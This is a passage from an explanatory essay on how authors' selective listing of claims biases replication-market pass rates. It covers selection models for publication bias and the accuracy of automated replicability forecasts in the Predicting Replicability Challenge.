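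An organiser who cannot test unlisted claims can at least ask how strong the private selection would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose authors are k times as likely to list a claim that would pass as one that would fail. Then

base-rate odds = listed-rate odds / k

The listed rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.

| k | Base rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 80% |
| 1.5 | 73% |
| 3 | 57% |
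| 4 | 50% |

If authors have a signal that is right with probability a and list the claims with good signals, k is a/(1 − a). The working range suggested earlier for authors relying on papers and memory, 0.6 to 0.75, gives k between 1.5 and 3, which would put the base rate between 57% and 73%. The true figure in the example is lower because its authors know each claim's exact chance of passing.

### What a selection model can recover

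A selection model is meant to estimate such ratios from the data. The best-developed example concerns publication bias. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows how replications reveal which results journals and researchers prefer to publish.

If each replication is the same size as the original study and there is no publication bias, the two results are draws from the same source. Pairs with a significant original and a non-significant replication should then be about as common as the reverse. Publication bias upsets this balance because publication depends on the original result and not on the replication. If there are 60 pairs of the first kind and six of the second, significant results must be ten times as likely to be published as non-significant ones.

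For any two results a and b, the general rule is

f(b, a) / f(a, b) = p(b) / p(a)

where f(b, a) is how often an original result b appears with a replication result a, and p is the chance of publication. When the two studies differ in size, the method also needs the standard error of each estimate.

Andrews and Kasy applied this method to the 18 economics experiments whose replications also had prediction markets. They estimated that non-significant results were only 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones. The estimate is imprecise, but they could firmly reject the hypothesis of no selection. A second method, which uses only the original estimates and their standard errors, gave 3.8%. It assumes that large and small studies don't measure systematically different effects. After they corrected for this bias, the 95% confidence intervals for 12 of the 18 effects included zero, compared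 with two before.

To apply the first method to listing, an organiser would need effect sizes and standard errors for both the original studies and the replications. A record of passes and failures isn't enough. The replications would have to measure the same effects as the originals, and the list would need to include at least some claims with weak original results. The method also assumes that authors choose claims based only on the reported result.

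That last assumption can fail when authors have private knowledge. Suppose they know which effects are real and list only those, regardless of how strong the published results look. Among the listed claims, the original and replication results are still two draws from the same source, so their order still doesn't matter. The method would find no selection, even though authors had filtered the list perfectly.

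Andrews and Kasy also analysed selection that depends on unreported results. In that case, replications can still be used to correct the estimates for individual published findings, but they cannot show how common each effect size was before selection. The same problem arises on a market. If a field has 1,000 claims and 320 of the 400 listed claims pass, the base rate could be 50%, with authors listing 64% of the claims that would pass and 16% of those that would fail. It could also be 80%, with authors listing 40% of each. Only results for unlisted claims can distinguish the two cases.

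Their *Supplement to the paper Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) includes a model that is closer to the case of an author with a private pilot. In it, publication depends on both the reported result and whether a second, unreported estimate of the same effect is significant. They used the model to test for hidden selection in the economics data and found no sign of it (p = 0.53), though 18 studies are too few to rule it out. An organiser could fit a similar model to listed claims, but the resulting base rate would depend heavily on assumptions about the pilots.

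Publication bias and selective listing also affect pass rates differently. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* proves that, in its model, suppressing non-significant results doesn't change the replication rate, because that rate counts only significant results. Authors who list selectively choose among those significant results, so they can change the rate directly.

### Forecasters trained on a biased list

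A biased list also misleads anyone who learns from it. Suppose a developer trains a program on the 400 listed claims and then uses it to forecast the whole field. If the program learns only that 80% of the listed claims pass, and so forecasts 80% for every claim, its Brier score on the field is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%.

A better program would also learn from the p-values. It would give claims with stronger evidence an 85% chance and the others 65%, which ranks the two groups correctly. But the true rates in the field are 70% and 30%, so its score is 0.28, still worse than always answering 50%. Using it to fill in the 600 missing results would give a base rate of 75%, the same wrong answer as weighting.

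The developer can use the base rate to correct most of the error. The odds of passing are 4 to 1 for listed claims and 1 to 1 across the field, so they can convert each forecast to odds and divide by four. The forecasts of 85% and 65% become 59% and 32%, and the score improves to 0.22, compared with 0.21 for the correct rates. The correction is imperfect because authors were more selective about claims with weak evidence.

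People can make the same mistake. A trader who has watched listed claims pass for years may expect too much of a random claim.

Training a program to imitate experts avoids depending on replication results, but the program may not be able to tell which claims will replicate. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) evaluated SCORE's automated systems, which were built to predict experts' judgements. The systems matched the overall spread of those judgements modestly well, but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not.

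### Machine forecasts on three sets of claims

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports the first results of a public competition for automated forecasts. Teams received hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects as training data. For each new claim, they got details of the paper, the wording of the result and, where available, its effect size and p-value. They then estimated the probability that the claim would replicate. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

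| Round | Claims scored | Source | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated | Gap between top- and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | SCORE | 0 of 10 | 52% | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | SCORE | 15 of 15 | 55% | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | Replicability Project: Health Behavior | 8 of 15 | 46% | 32 points |

(The fourth column uses each team's best set of forecasts. The last compares the replication rates of the claims that received the highest and lowest forecasts.)

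*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organisers' preprint on the first two rounds, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Before the second round, teams received the outcomes of the first, which came from the same programme as the new claims. This probably helped, but seven new teams also joined and the others had time to improve their methods. The two groups of human forecasters in SCORE had done somewhat better, though on a different set of claims.

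In the third round, forecasts still separated stronger claims from weaker ones fairly well, but the highest forecasts were much too high. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have carried over the replication rate from the earlier rounds, which was almost 10 points higher. It also notes that the round had only 41 claims and that they came from a different project. None of these explanations involves authors choosing which claims to submit.

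Carrying over the wrong rate could explain only part of the decline. Forecasts that are 10 points too high on average add about 0.01 to the Brier score. That could push a team from just below 0.25 to just above it, but several teams scored much worse. For comparison, carrying the 80% listed rate over to a field with a base rate of 50% would add 0.09. The drop in the replication rate could itself be due to chance, since the 46% rate is based on 41 claims and has a margin of error of about 15 points.

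The Center for Open Science says automated forecasts need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way to evaluate research. Until they do, an organiser should not substitute them for replicating a sample of unlisted claims.
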